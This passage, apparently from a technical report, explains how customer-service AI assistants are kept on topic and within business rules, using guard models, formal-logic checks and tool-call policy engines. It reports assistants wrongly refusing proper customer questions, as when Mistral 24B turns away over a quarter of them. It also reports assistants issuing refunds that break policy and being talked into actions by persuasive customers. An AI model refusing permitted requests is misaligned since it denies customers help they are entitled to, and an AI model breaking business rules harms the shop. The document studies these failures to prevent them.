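These explanations suggest different remedies. If the system prompt gets lost in a long text, the software can repeat the scope next to each new message. Lei and colleagues tested additions that do roughly this, but their published gains come from single messages and may not carry over to the thirtieth turn. If the model is continuing a pattern set by its earlier answers, the developer may do better to start a new conversation with a short summary of the old one, which removes those answers and shortens the text. The summary may omit something important, such as the customer's remark that she has no receipt. If it says that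 the assistant was helping with an essay, the new conversation starts off-topic.

Ju's remedy is a separate classifier that checks every message before it reaches the assistant. If the classifier reads only the system prompt and the newest message, as Chua and colleagues' does, it classifies the pancake recipe the same way in the first turn and the thirtieth. But it can't interpret a follow-up such as "And the blue one?" NVIDIA's guard model can, because it reads the whole conversation, but a long conversation might then affect its decisions too. A compromise would be to give the classifier only the last two or three turns.

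### The price of a wrong refusal

The OffTopicEval score gives equal weight to accepting proper questions and refusing off-topic ones. A shop's traffic is much less balanced. Suppose that 200 of its next 10,000 messages are plainly off-topic and the rest are proper questions about returns. At the English rates that Lei and colleagues measured, four assistants would make these mistakes:

| Assistant | Off-topic messages answered | Proper questions refused | OffTopicEval score |
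|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 19 | 97.45 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 61 | 37 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to return to the system prompt | 3 | 168 | 94.99 |
| Mistral 24B | 0 | 2,632 | 79.96 |

Mistral scores much better than plain Llama but would turn away more than a quarter of the shop's customers. The addition that raises Llama's score by 41 points would prevent 58 off-topic answers at the shop but cause 131 more wrong refusals. Real customers might fare worse than the table suggests, because Lei and colleagues kept only the in-scope questions that all three of their checkers agreed on. This leaves out borderline questions, where wrong refusals are most likely.

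As with uncertain answers, the threshold depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Refusing is cheaper when the chance that a message is off-topic exceeds the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the sum of both costs. If a wrong refusal costs the shop $2 and a free essay costs 5 cents of computing, the shop should refuse only when it is more than about 98% sure that the message is off-topic. For a pharmacy's delivery assistant, an answer about drug doses might cost $200 on average in complaints and legal trouble. If a wrong refusal still costs $2, the threshold drops to about 1%. The same assistant could use a high threshold for essays and a low one for medical questions, perhaps by adding a denied topic for medicine to a lenient scope check.

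This calculation works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Chua and colleagues found that the cross-encoder's probabilities closely matched the actual share of off-topic messages in their invented test set, especially at high confidence. A shop would have to check this with messages from its own customers.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* warns that wrong refusals may also be more common for some user groups and topics than for others. It advises developers to set thresholds on representative traffic and keep monitoring the errors. In Lei and colleagues' test, Mistral 24B accepted 73% of in-scope questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. A shop that tested it only in English wouldn't know that it refused about half of the in-scope questions in Hindi.

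A refusal does less damage if it offers the customer another way to get an answer. When *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about academic policy, rejects a question as out of scope, it searches its policy documents for the words in the question that relate to its subject. If it finds something, it offers the user reworded questions to click on. This helps when a legitimate question contains an out-of-scope word. At the shop, a customer might ask, "My doctor says the wool is giving me a rash, can I send the jacket back?", which a scope check could easily mistake for a medical question. With the same method, she might see "Can I return a jacket that I have worn?" and get her answer with one more click.

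## Checking answers against written business rules

A customer tells the refund assistant that she bought a jacket 45 days ago and still has the receipt. The assistant replies, "Yes, you can get a refund." The reply is on topic, and a grounding check might pass it because the policy page offers refunds to customers with a receipt. To find the mistake, a check has to apply the policy's 30-day limit to the 45 days in the customer's message.

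A guard model can read the written policy and identify the rules that the conversation breaks, or software can translate the policy and the answer into formal logic and compute whether they conflict. Both methods check what the assistant tells the customer. Stopping a forbidden refund before it goes through requires a separate check on the tool call.

### Guard models that read the policy

Most guard models learn a fixed list of harm categories in training. A newer kind receives the organisation's policy along with the conversation, so a shop can change what the model looks for by editing the policy. In the jacket example, the model would get the shop's three numbered rules, the two messages and an instruction to list the rules that the assistant broke. The correct output is rule 1, the 30-day limit.

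Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured how well current models do this. The team, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used language models to write 1,000 conversations, with about 13 turns each, on ten subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies:

- Level 0 has about 16 rules that stand alone. The average conversation breaks five or six of them. Just over half of the rules are distractors, which concern the same subject but don't apply to anything the chatbot did.
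- Level 1 adds exceptions and conditional requirements, for about 29 rules in all. At the shop, an exception might allow late returns of faulty goods, and a conditional rule might require staff approval for refunds above $200.
- Level 2 has about 33 rules, written in the vocabulary of an invented policy framework. The model has to learn the terms from the policy, because it can't have met them in training.

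One privacy conversation shows what makes Level 1 harder. A user under pressure from an editor and a deadline gets advice from a chatbot on using a named person's social media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to say that this is general information rather than legal advice. An exception waives that rule in this situation, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer has cleared it. The chatbot does neither, so it has broken the exception's requirement but not the basic rule.

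The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Cases it refused to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 5.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4% | 30.6% | 12.4% | 2.2% |
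| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% | 0.4% |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2% | 31.9% | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9% | 24.8% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The last two are guard models that accept a custom policy, and the others are general models. Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the best performer because it leads on a partial-credit measure, although Claude Opus 4.7 matched more lists exactly at Levels 0 and 2. The scores exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which a live system would still have to handle.

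These percentages understate accuracy on individual rules, because a mistake on any rule counts as a complete failure. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 16 right with probability *a*¹⁶. A score of 54% therefore corresponds to an *a* of about 96%. With the same accuracy per rule, the model would judge all the rules correctly in about 88% of conversations for a shop with three simple rules.

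The same calculation also gives GPT-5.5 about 96% per rule at Level 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two levels to exceptions and conditions, but for GPT-5.5 the longer list is enough to explain it. Dependencies do seem to hurt weaker models. Grok 4.3 falls from about 96% per rule to 94%, and the larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard model from 94% to 87%. At Level 2, even GPT-5.5 drops to about 94%.

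Wrong labels may also hold the scores down. Three language models voted on which rules each conversation broke, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard model would match every label on a 29-rule list only about 56% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well people do on the task, so it's hard to know how much guard models could still improve.

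People make similar mistakes when they read rules. At Level 0, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it, so GPT-5.5 could blame the chatbot for a claim the chatbot had only quoted. At Level 1, models applied exceptions too readily, because one phrase resembled the condition. A refund checker might likewise apply an exception for faulty goods when a customer writes, "It isn't faulty, I just don't like it."

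### Checking one rule at a time

A developer can also ask about each rule separately. The benchmark tested this with the relevant exceptions and conditions already attached to each rule. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B then matched 42.3% of the Level 1 lists, up from 2.0%. GPT-5.5 improved from 35.3% to 51.5% at Level 1 but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% at Level 0, where there were no dependencies to sort out. On unfamiliar frameworks, neither model gained much in absolute terms. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B reached 8.0%, and GPT-5.5 stayed at about 12%.

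The small guard model therefore seems able to apply a rule once somebody has collected everything that bears on it. A shop could do that work once, when it writes the policy. But each conversation then needs a separate request for every rule, so a policy with 29 rules takes 29 requests. Some guard models also don't benefit enough to be useful. FlexGuard, tested only in this way, matched 6.2% of the Level 1 lists, and DynaGuard and ShieldLM matched none.

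Letting a model work in several steps also helped. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 matched 33.3% of the Level 1 lists by itself and 41.1% inside Claude Code, an agent program that lets the model break up the task and check its intermediate results. This approach might suit an overnight review of conversations better than a live chat.

*SafePyramid* gives little idea of how many false alarms a shop would get, because its conversations break at least five rules on average, while most conversations about returning a jacket presumably break none.

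### Standard guardrails on policy-based examples

A guardrail that doesn't read the policy can still catch violations that fall within its own categories. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well guardrails do this. The benchmark, also known as GuardSet-X, uses more than 150 real policy documents, including company conduct rules, professional guidance for lawyers and the EU AI Act. Language models wrote examples that broke a specific rule, then rewrote each one into a harmless example on the same topic.

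The main score is again F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If a guardrail flags 40 examples and 30 of them are among the 60 real violations, its precision is 75%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.60. If half the examples are harmful, a guardrail that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667, which is a useful baseline for the following results.

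| Guardrail | EU AI Act: F1 | EU AI Act: recall | Finance: F1 | Finance: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrail | 0.283 | 27.1% | 0.641 | 53.0% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.025 | 1.3% | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 0.566 | 72.7% | 0.865 | 77.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.679 | 79.3% | 0.904 | 86.0% |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 0.667 | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |

Of the 19 guardrails, only Granite Guardian 3B, a small model from IBM, beat the baseline on the EU AI Act examples, and only narrowly. Bedrock missed nearly three-quarters of the violations. Its published F1 and recall are probably averages over many risk categories, and precision can't be calculated from such averages, so the precision of about 30% that they would imply, which is worse than flagging at random, is probably not reliable.

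The EU AI Act examples include subliminal manipulation and biased insurance decisions, which have little to do with hate speech or violence. Azure's near-zero recall is therefore unsurprising for a filter with four harm categories. The benchmark mostly measures how much a vendor's categories overlap with rules the vendor didn't write. It doesn't test Bedrock's newer check for written rules, which customers must build from their own policy.

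### Turning the rules into logic

That newer check is AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it works. Language models translate text into logic, and a program called an SMT solver does the reasoning. The solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once.

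In the first stage, before launch, the developer uploads the policy document and the software splits it into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that can become rules, defines variables for them and writes the rules in a standard logic language. If the rules contain an error such as faulty syntax, the model gets the error message and tries again. The software then merges the passages and looks for variables with similar meanings, so that "days since purchase" on one page and "age of order" on another don't become separate variables.

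For the refund policy, the variables might be `daysSincePurchase`, `hasReceipt`, `refundAmount`, `staffApproved` and `refundAllowed`. The rules might be:

1. If `daysSincePurchase` is over 30, `refundAllowed` is false.
2. If `hasReceipt` is false, `refundAllowed` is false.
3. If `refundAmount` is over 200 and `staffApproved` is false, `refundAllowed` is false.
4. If the purchase is at most 30 days old, the customer has a receipt, and the amount is at most 200 or staff have approved it, `refundAllowed` is true.

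The first three rules only forbid refunds, so without the fourth the solver could never prove that a customer is entitled to one. The fourth is easy to leave out because the first three already contain every condition in the policy.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls variable descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. If `daysSincePurchase` is described only as "age of the purchase", the model may not translate "six weeks ago" correctly. A better description would include an instruction to convert weeks to days and an example. AWS also warns against rules without an "if". If the software translates "Customers can get refunds" into an unconditional statement that `refundAllowed` is true, any message about a customer who can't get a refund would contradict the policy.

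The second stage runs on each answer. Several language models independently translate the customer's question and the assistant's reply into premises, the facts of the case, and claims, the statements to check. For the jacket they should produce:

- Premises: `daysSincePurchase` = 45, `hasReceipt` = true
- Claim: `refundAllowed` = true

The solver adds these to the four rules. Since 45 is greater than 30, rule 1 makes `refundAllowed` false, but the claim requires it to be true. No assignment of values can satisfy both, so the result is INVALID, and the finding lists rule 1 as the reason.

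### The seven possible results

For each claim, the solver checks whether the rules and premises allow it to be true and whether they allow it to be false. These two checks give four possible results.

| Result | Can be true | Can be false | What the customer wrote before the assistant replied, "Yes, you can get a refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Yes | No | "I paid $80 for it 20 days ago and I have the receipt." |
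| INVALID | No | Yes | "I bought it 45 days ago and I have the receipt." |
| SATISFIABLE | Yes | Yes | "I paid $80 for it 20 days ago." |
| IMPOSSIBLE | No | No | "I have the receipt, but I don't have the receipt any more." |

In the third row, the refund depends on a receipt that the customer hasn't mentioned. The finding includes one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, and comparing them reveals the missing condition. The application can then have the assistant ask about the receipt. The check can therefore catch an omission that a grounding check would probably miss. An IMPOSSIBLE result means that the premises contradict each other or the policy, or that the policy contradicts itself.

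The other three results mean that part of the process failed before the solver could produce a verdict. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means the models' translations differed too much. If the customer writes, "I got it about a month ago," one model might enter 30 days and another 31, which changes the answer. TOO_COMPLEX means the text was too long or its logic too difficult, for example because it involved exponents. NO_TRANSLATIONS means some or all of the text matched no variable, as with a question about wool socks.

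The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree in meaning, so two out of three gives 0.67. An and colleagues report a default threshold of three out of three. The solver also makes this comparison, so it can identify two differently written formulas as equivalent.

When a reply contains several claims, the overall result is the worst one found, so valid claims can't offset a false promise. But AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim, so an application that checks only the overall result might ask the customer to clarify one sentence and miss a proven error in the next.

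A solver is most useful when rules interact. An and colleagues use the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. A senior gets 40% off but pays a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. She has $35.40 and asks whether she can get in. The ordinary calculation takes 40% off the low-season price of $37.50, which leaves $22.50, then adds the $10 fee and then the tax, for a total of $35.75. A chatbot tells her she can't afford it.

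But the park also sells credits worth $1 for 60 cents each. Using them lowers her discount to 25%, which brings the fee before tax to $38.13. She can pay $15 of this with credits that cost her $9, and the other $23.13 in cash. With tax, she spends about $35.34 and gets in with six cents left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver returned SATISFIABLE and gave a counterexample in which she buys credits.

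### Where the 99% comes from

AWS's launch post for the service, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives no test set or method for the figure in its title. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), an AWS announcement from the same month, states the claim differently, as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The closest published evidence is the paper by An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS. Its first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), came out three months after the launch.

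The paper claims more than 99% soundness, which is different from accuracy. Soundness is 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. On ConditionalQA-logic, the test set behind the main comparison, the check made 1,689 decisions and wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

AWS's check approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers in the test set (14.9%), and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100% on the same data. The figures for other methods show how much AWS's check sacrifices to make so few wrong approvals.

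| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 43.5% |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
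| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| Approving nothing (calculated) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

Ten of the check's 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18, so the 99% is not the share of approvals that are right. It is also not the share of all answers that the check classifies correctly, or the share of correct answers that it recognises.

An and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately. They wrote the check for regulated industries, where approving a false answer is the more serious mistake, and made approving valid answers a secondary goal. When the check doesn't approve an answer, the assistant can use the finding to ask a question or rewrite its reply.

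Whether the trade-off suits a shop depends on its traffic and costs. Suppose 900 of an assistant's next 1,000 answers are valid. At the rates in the table, the strictest version of the logic-based check would approve about 134 valid answers and 2 wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would approve about 495 valid answers and 9 wrong ones. If the shop withheld everything else, the logic-based check would prevent 7 more false promises but withhold 361 more valid answers. It would be cheaper only if a false promise cost more than about 50 times as much as a withheld answer. In the shop's earlier figures, a false promise costs $20 and a withheld answer $2, which is a ratio of 10. For a bank or an insurer, the ratio might well be above 50.

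### A proof about the translation

The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, so it can't have caused the 10 wrong approvals. If a test fails and developers are sure of their rules, AWS advises them to check the translation first. For a verdict to be correct, the translation of the policy into rules and the translation of the conversation into premises and claims must both preserve the meaning.

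Suppose the relevant rule is right 97% of the time and the translation of the conversation 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are right in

0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92,

or about 92% of cases. Independence makes little difference here. Errors of 3% and 5% can't affect more than 8% of cases between them, so the result is never below 92%, and it rises to 95% if the errors always coincide. An error also doesn't always change the verdict. If the translation enters 46 days instead of 45, the refund is still too late.

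A faulty rule, though, causes the same error in every case it affects. If the software turns "within 30 days" into "fewer than 30 days", every customer who comes on day 30 gets the wrong answer, along with a proof supporting it. The chance of such a mistake also grows with the number of rules. If each rule has a 97% chance of being translated correctly, a policy with 20 rules has about a 54% chance of containing no errors.

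Independence matters much more when several models translate the same text. If each of three models is wrong 5% of the time, independently, all three are wrong together in only one case in 8,000. If they share the same misunderstanding, all three could be wrong together in as many as one case in 20, and the wrong translation would get full confidence because the models agree.

*FCP* (2026), which uses formal logic to check text written by language models, reports a case in which the models translating the rules and the models being tested made the same mistake. A gift card program had to reject any payment that would take a card's balance over $500. Payments of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus, and the instructions didn't make clear whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Read literally, they required the program to accept a payment of $495.01, even though the bonus would push the card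 over the limit. The two models that independently translated the rules both counted the bonus and rejected the payment. The three models under test did the same, so the system issued three false certificates.

*FCP* addressed this by adding a translator told to choose the reading that no other translator had chosen. Any requirement that depended on the difference went to a person. This removed all three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. The researchers designed this remedy after seeing the failure, so it needs a test on new cases.

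The refund policy has a similar problem, because "within 30 days" could mean 30 days from purchase or from delivery. For a jacket that took a week to arrive, the two readings can give opposite answers. Every model might assume purchase, but only someone who knows what the shop intended can say which reading is correct.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checking whether the two logical versions are equivalent. This test needs no correct translation for comparison. A mismatch shows that at least one step went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence, since a mistranslation such as "fewer than 30 days" would survive the round trip unchanged. Better training may reduce the number of errors. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language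 Formalization* (2026) describes using a language model to generate training data, consisting of questions and answers from policy documents and their translations into logic.

AWS gives developers several ways to look for errors before launch. A fidelity report links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how faithfully they represent it. The solver can also generate scenarios, such as a refund on day 30 with a receipt, which someone at the shop marks as possible or impossible. Developers can add questions and answers with the results they expect, which tests the translation of real conversations as well as the rules. Questions about refunds on days 30 and 31 would be useful tests for the shop.

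### What the check takes on trust

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists the limits of the service. The service doesn't protect against prompt attacks, and it can't detect off-topic answers because it ignores text unrelated to the policy. It supports only US English. It needs the complete reply, so it can't check an answer while the assistant is still displaying it word by word. Checks take longer when the policy has more variables.

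The service also only detects problems. When the solver proves that the jacket answer breaks rule 1, Bedrock returns the finding but doesn't block or change the answer. The developer has to write code that withholds the answer or sends it back to the assistant with the broken rule for another attempt.

A VALID result covers only facts that the policy has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for whether the student has a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the result may be VALID. At the shop, a customer could write, "I paid $80 for it 20 days ago, and I have a receipt that I made myself." The models would set `hasReceipt` to true, and the solver would prove that the refund is allowed.

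The finding would probably list the home-made receipt as an untranslated premise. AWS advises developers to treat untranslated text as a warning, but an application that checks only for a VALID result would miss it. Adding a variable for forged receipts would catch this customer, but not one who never mentions the forgery.

Even when a fact has a variable, the check accepts it without comparing it with the shop's records. The man with the $450 coffee machine could write that he bought it last week, he has the receipt and a manager has approved the refund. If the assistant agrees to the refund, the translation sets `staffApproved` to true, every rule holds and the result is VALID, even if no manager approved it.

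## Validating data and actions before they take effect

The man with the $450 coffee machine could get past the policy check by claiming that a manager had approved his refund. A check on the refund itself could look for that approval in the shop's records. But it would have to inspect the tool call, which platform guardrails don't always do.

Converse is Bedrock's interface for conversational applications. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail attached to a Converse request evaluates text in prompts and responses, but not tool definitions, tool-call arguments or tool results, whichever filters the developer has switched on.

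The gap in Converse remains, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) introduced guardrails at the gateway of AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. The gateway sits between an agent and its tools, so a guardrail there can inspect the inputs and outputs of each tool call.

Even there, the standard filters would probably pass the coffee machine refund, so the shop needs checks written for refunds.

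### One refund, six checks

Suppose a customer's order cost $110, made up of $70 for a jacket and $40 for a saucepan. The shop refunded the saucepan last week. Twelve days after the purchase, she asks to return the jacket too. The assistant adds the jacket's price to the order total, which already includes it, and writes this tool call:

`issue_refund(order_id: "10482", amount: 180.00, reason: "changed_mind")`

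The first check covers format. A schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, might require a five-digit order number, a positive amount with at most two decimal places, and one of three reason codes. This request meets all these conditions.

Software can also enforce a schema while the model is writing, a technique known as constrained decoding. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the others to total 100%. In a simplified example where each reason code is one token, the model might give "unhappy" 60%, "changed_mind" 30% and "faulty" 10%. If "unhappy" isn't in the schema, the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

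The output is then always well formed, but it may be false. If a customer returns a jacket because the wool gives her a rash and no code fits, the model still has to choose one, and it might choose "faulty". Without the constraint, the model might write an invalid code, which would at least cause a visible error. An "other" code would solve this particular problem.

The second check tests whether the values make sense together and with the order, for example whether the item prices add up to the total and the return date comes after the purchase date. This check stops the $180 request because the order was only $110. A schema couldn't have stopped it, because schemas can set a fixed maximum but the right maximum here is different for every order.

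The assistant is told that the amount is too high, so it tries again with $110. The third check compares the request with the current state of the account. The shop has already refunded $40 of the $110 order, so the request exceeds the $70 left to refund. This check also confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

The assistant's third attempt is for the correct amount, $70. The fourth check confirms that the assistant has permission to issue this kind of refund, perhaps to the original card but not to a gift card. The fifth applies the $200 limit, and the sixth requires human approval if the refund exceeds it. The table shows how all six checks apply to the three attempts and the coffee machine.

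| Check | $180 on a $110 order | $110 after a $40 refund | $70 for the jacket | $450 for the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Meaning | Stop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Account state | – | Stop | Pass | Pass |
| Permission | – | – | Pass | Pass |
| Spending limit | – | – | Pass | Over the limit |
| Human approval | – | – | Not needed | Waits for staff |

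The $180 request would have passed the spending limit, so a shop that relied on that limit alone would have lost $110 on the jacket. The limit also needs to apply to the total of several refunds. Otherwise the assistant could refund the coffee machine in three payments of $150, each under $200 and together no more than the order's price.

Timing can also cause duplicate refunds. If the payment service doesn't respond, the assistant may send the $70 refund request again while the first is still going through and doesn't yet show on the account. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking tool calls, solves this by recording each approved call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the record stays in place and blocks a second attempt.

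### Deciding outside the model

If ordinary code runs the six checks, the customer's arguments have no effect on the decision. The customer who missed the 30-day window by three weeks is asking for a refund on day 51. The code compares 51 with 30 and rejects the request, whatever she and the assistant agreed over the previous nine turns. If the developer listed the checks in the system prompt instead, the same model would request the refund and decide whether to allow it, and a persuasive customer could influence both steps.

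The shop can put the code in the refund function or use a policy engine, which stores the rules separately and applies them to every tool call. Amazon's version, Policy in AgentCore, became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. A call goes ahead only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so the engine blocks any call the rules don't cover.

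Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example rule that would nearly suit the shop. The rule lets users with the role "refund-agent" use the refund tool if the amount is less than 200. The shop requires approval only for refunds above $200, so the rule would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $200.

Developers can also describe a rule in plain English and have the service translate it into Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning then checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. It can't determine which limit the shop intended, so somebody still has to check whether the rule should say "less than 200" or "at most 200".

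Cedar rules consider only the current request. For rules about earlier events, AWS offers Dogwood, a newer language that builds on Cedar. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. The shop could write the same rule for an order number and an amount. The coffee machine refund would then depend on a tool's response, and the customer's claim about a manager would count for nothing. (The approval tool must get its answer from a real member of staff, of course.)

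AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to limit each approval to one use and cap a running total. With a cap of $200 per session, the engine would allow the first $150 payment for the coffee machine but block the second, which would bring the total to $300.

These rules cover only events in the same session and look back at most 24 hours, so they would miss last week's saucepan refund. The calling application also chooses the session's ID, and a new ID resets the running total. The shop therefore still needs its own order records for the state check. InfoQ (2026) also reports that the tools that analyse Cedar rules for logical errors don't work on Dogwood's rules about past events.

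Microsoft's equivalent is the Agent Control Specification, an open standard that it launched in June 2026. Different agent frameworks can use the same rules file, so a team can change frameworks without rewriting its rules. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) listed five checkpoints at launch. A later Microsoft description lists eight, including one just before a tool call and one just after it. At each checkpoint, the rules can allow an action, allow it with a warning, deny it, or escalate it to a person.

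Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is still in public preview and keeps no memory between checks. Each time, the application has to supply everything the rules need, such as the order total, earlier refunds and approval status, and then carry out the verdict. If the check itself fails, the verdict is a refusal. But if the application takes the approval status from the conversation, the coffee machine customer could still influence the verdict through what he says.

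The rules can also use the output of a classifier or a language model acting as a judge. A decision made outside the assistant's model may therefore still depend on another model, which persuasive text might also influence.

### The tau-bench tests and pass^k

τ-bench (tau-bench) and its successors are the best-known tests of whether assistants follow business rules when they act. A language model plays the customer, and the assistant has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. *CAST* (2026) reports that the retail part has 115 tasks, such as cancellations, returns and address changes, and 15 tools, seven of which can change data.

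At the end of a conversation, the test compares the database with the state it should be in. *Counsel* (2026) adds that the assistant must have given the customer any required information, such as the price. The second version, τ²-bench, covers airline, retail and telecom customers. Newer related benchmarks test other parts of the job. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the assistant has to find the right procedure, and sometimes the right tool, in a collection of documents. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI system builds the entire assistant from a company's records before simulated customers try it.

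An assistant that handles a request correctly once may fail the next time, because models choose their words partly at random. The measure pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass^k = *p*^*k*.

If *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, then *p*ᵏ = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. An assistant that handles a request correctly 80% of the time will handle it correctly for four customers in a row only about 41% of the time.

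Testers estimate pass^k from *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* succeeded, by calculating how likely it is that *k* attempts drawn from the record would all be successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 4, this gives 70/210, or 33%. The figure is lower than 41% because each success drawn leaves fewer in the record. Testers then average the result over all tasks.

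If attempts are independent, an assistant with an average success rate of 80% across many tasks can have a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%. It is 41% only when every task has the same success rate. If the assistant always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest, pass^4 is 80%.

Real assistants fall somewhere in between. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran each of 200 τ²-bench tasks 50 times. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. The 200 tasks were those left after screening with another model, and that screening may have favoured tasks with mixed results. Still, one successful test of a refund isn't enough to show that an assistant will handle it reliably.

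Sankar and colleagues report some of the latest τ²-bench scores, but only for fairly small open models. The best of these, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 84.9% of the tasks. If that is its true average, its pass^4 is at least 52%.

Some failures may come from errors in the test. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used a corrected version of the airline tasks because the original has wrong reference answers, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, also repaired invalid tasks. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable.

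Success on these tests also doesn't show that the assistant followed the policy. If the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a refund and the assistant skips it, the database can still end up in the right state. To measure such violations, researchers have to examine each tool call.

### Turning a written policy into checks on tool calls

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), from the company Corners, checked an assistant's actions before they took effect. The assistant was based on the open model gemma-4-26B. Without outside checks, 66.3% of the changes it made in the airline tasks broke at least one of the policy clauses the team had encoded. The team used a language model to turn the written policy into rules for each tool. Ordinary software then applies those rules in microseconds without calling a model.

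| Tasks | Rules | Changes made | Changes breaking policy | Violation rate | Compliant changes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 |
| Airline | On | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 |
| Retail | Off | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 |
| Retail | On | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 |

In the last column, the airline assistant made almost as many compliant changes with the rules in place as without them, and the retail assistant made more. This suggests that the low violation rate didn't come from refusing nearly everything. The assistant also became more consistent, as the ratio of pass^5 to pass^1 rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

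The 66.3% violation rate without the rules depends heavily on how one reads an ambiguous sentence in the airline's policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the rate drops to 36.8%. The rules still make a large difference under that reading.

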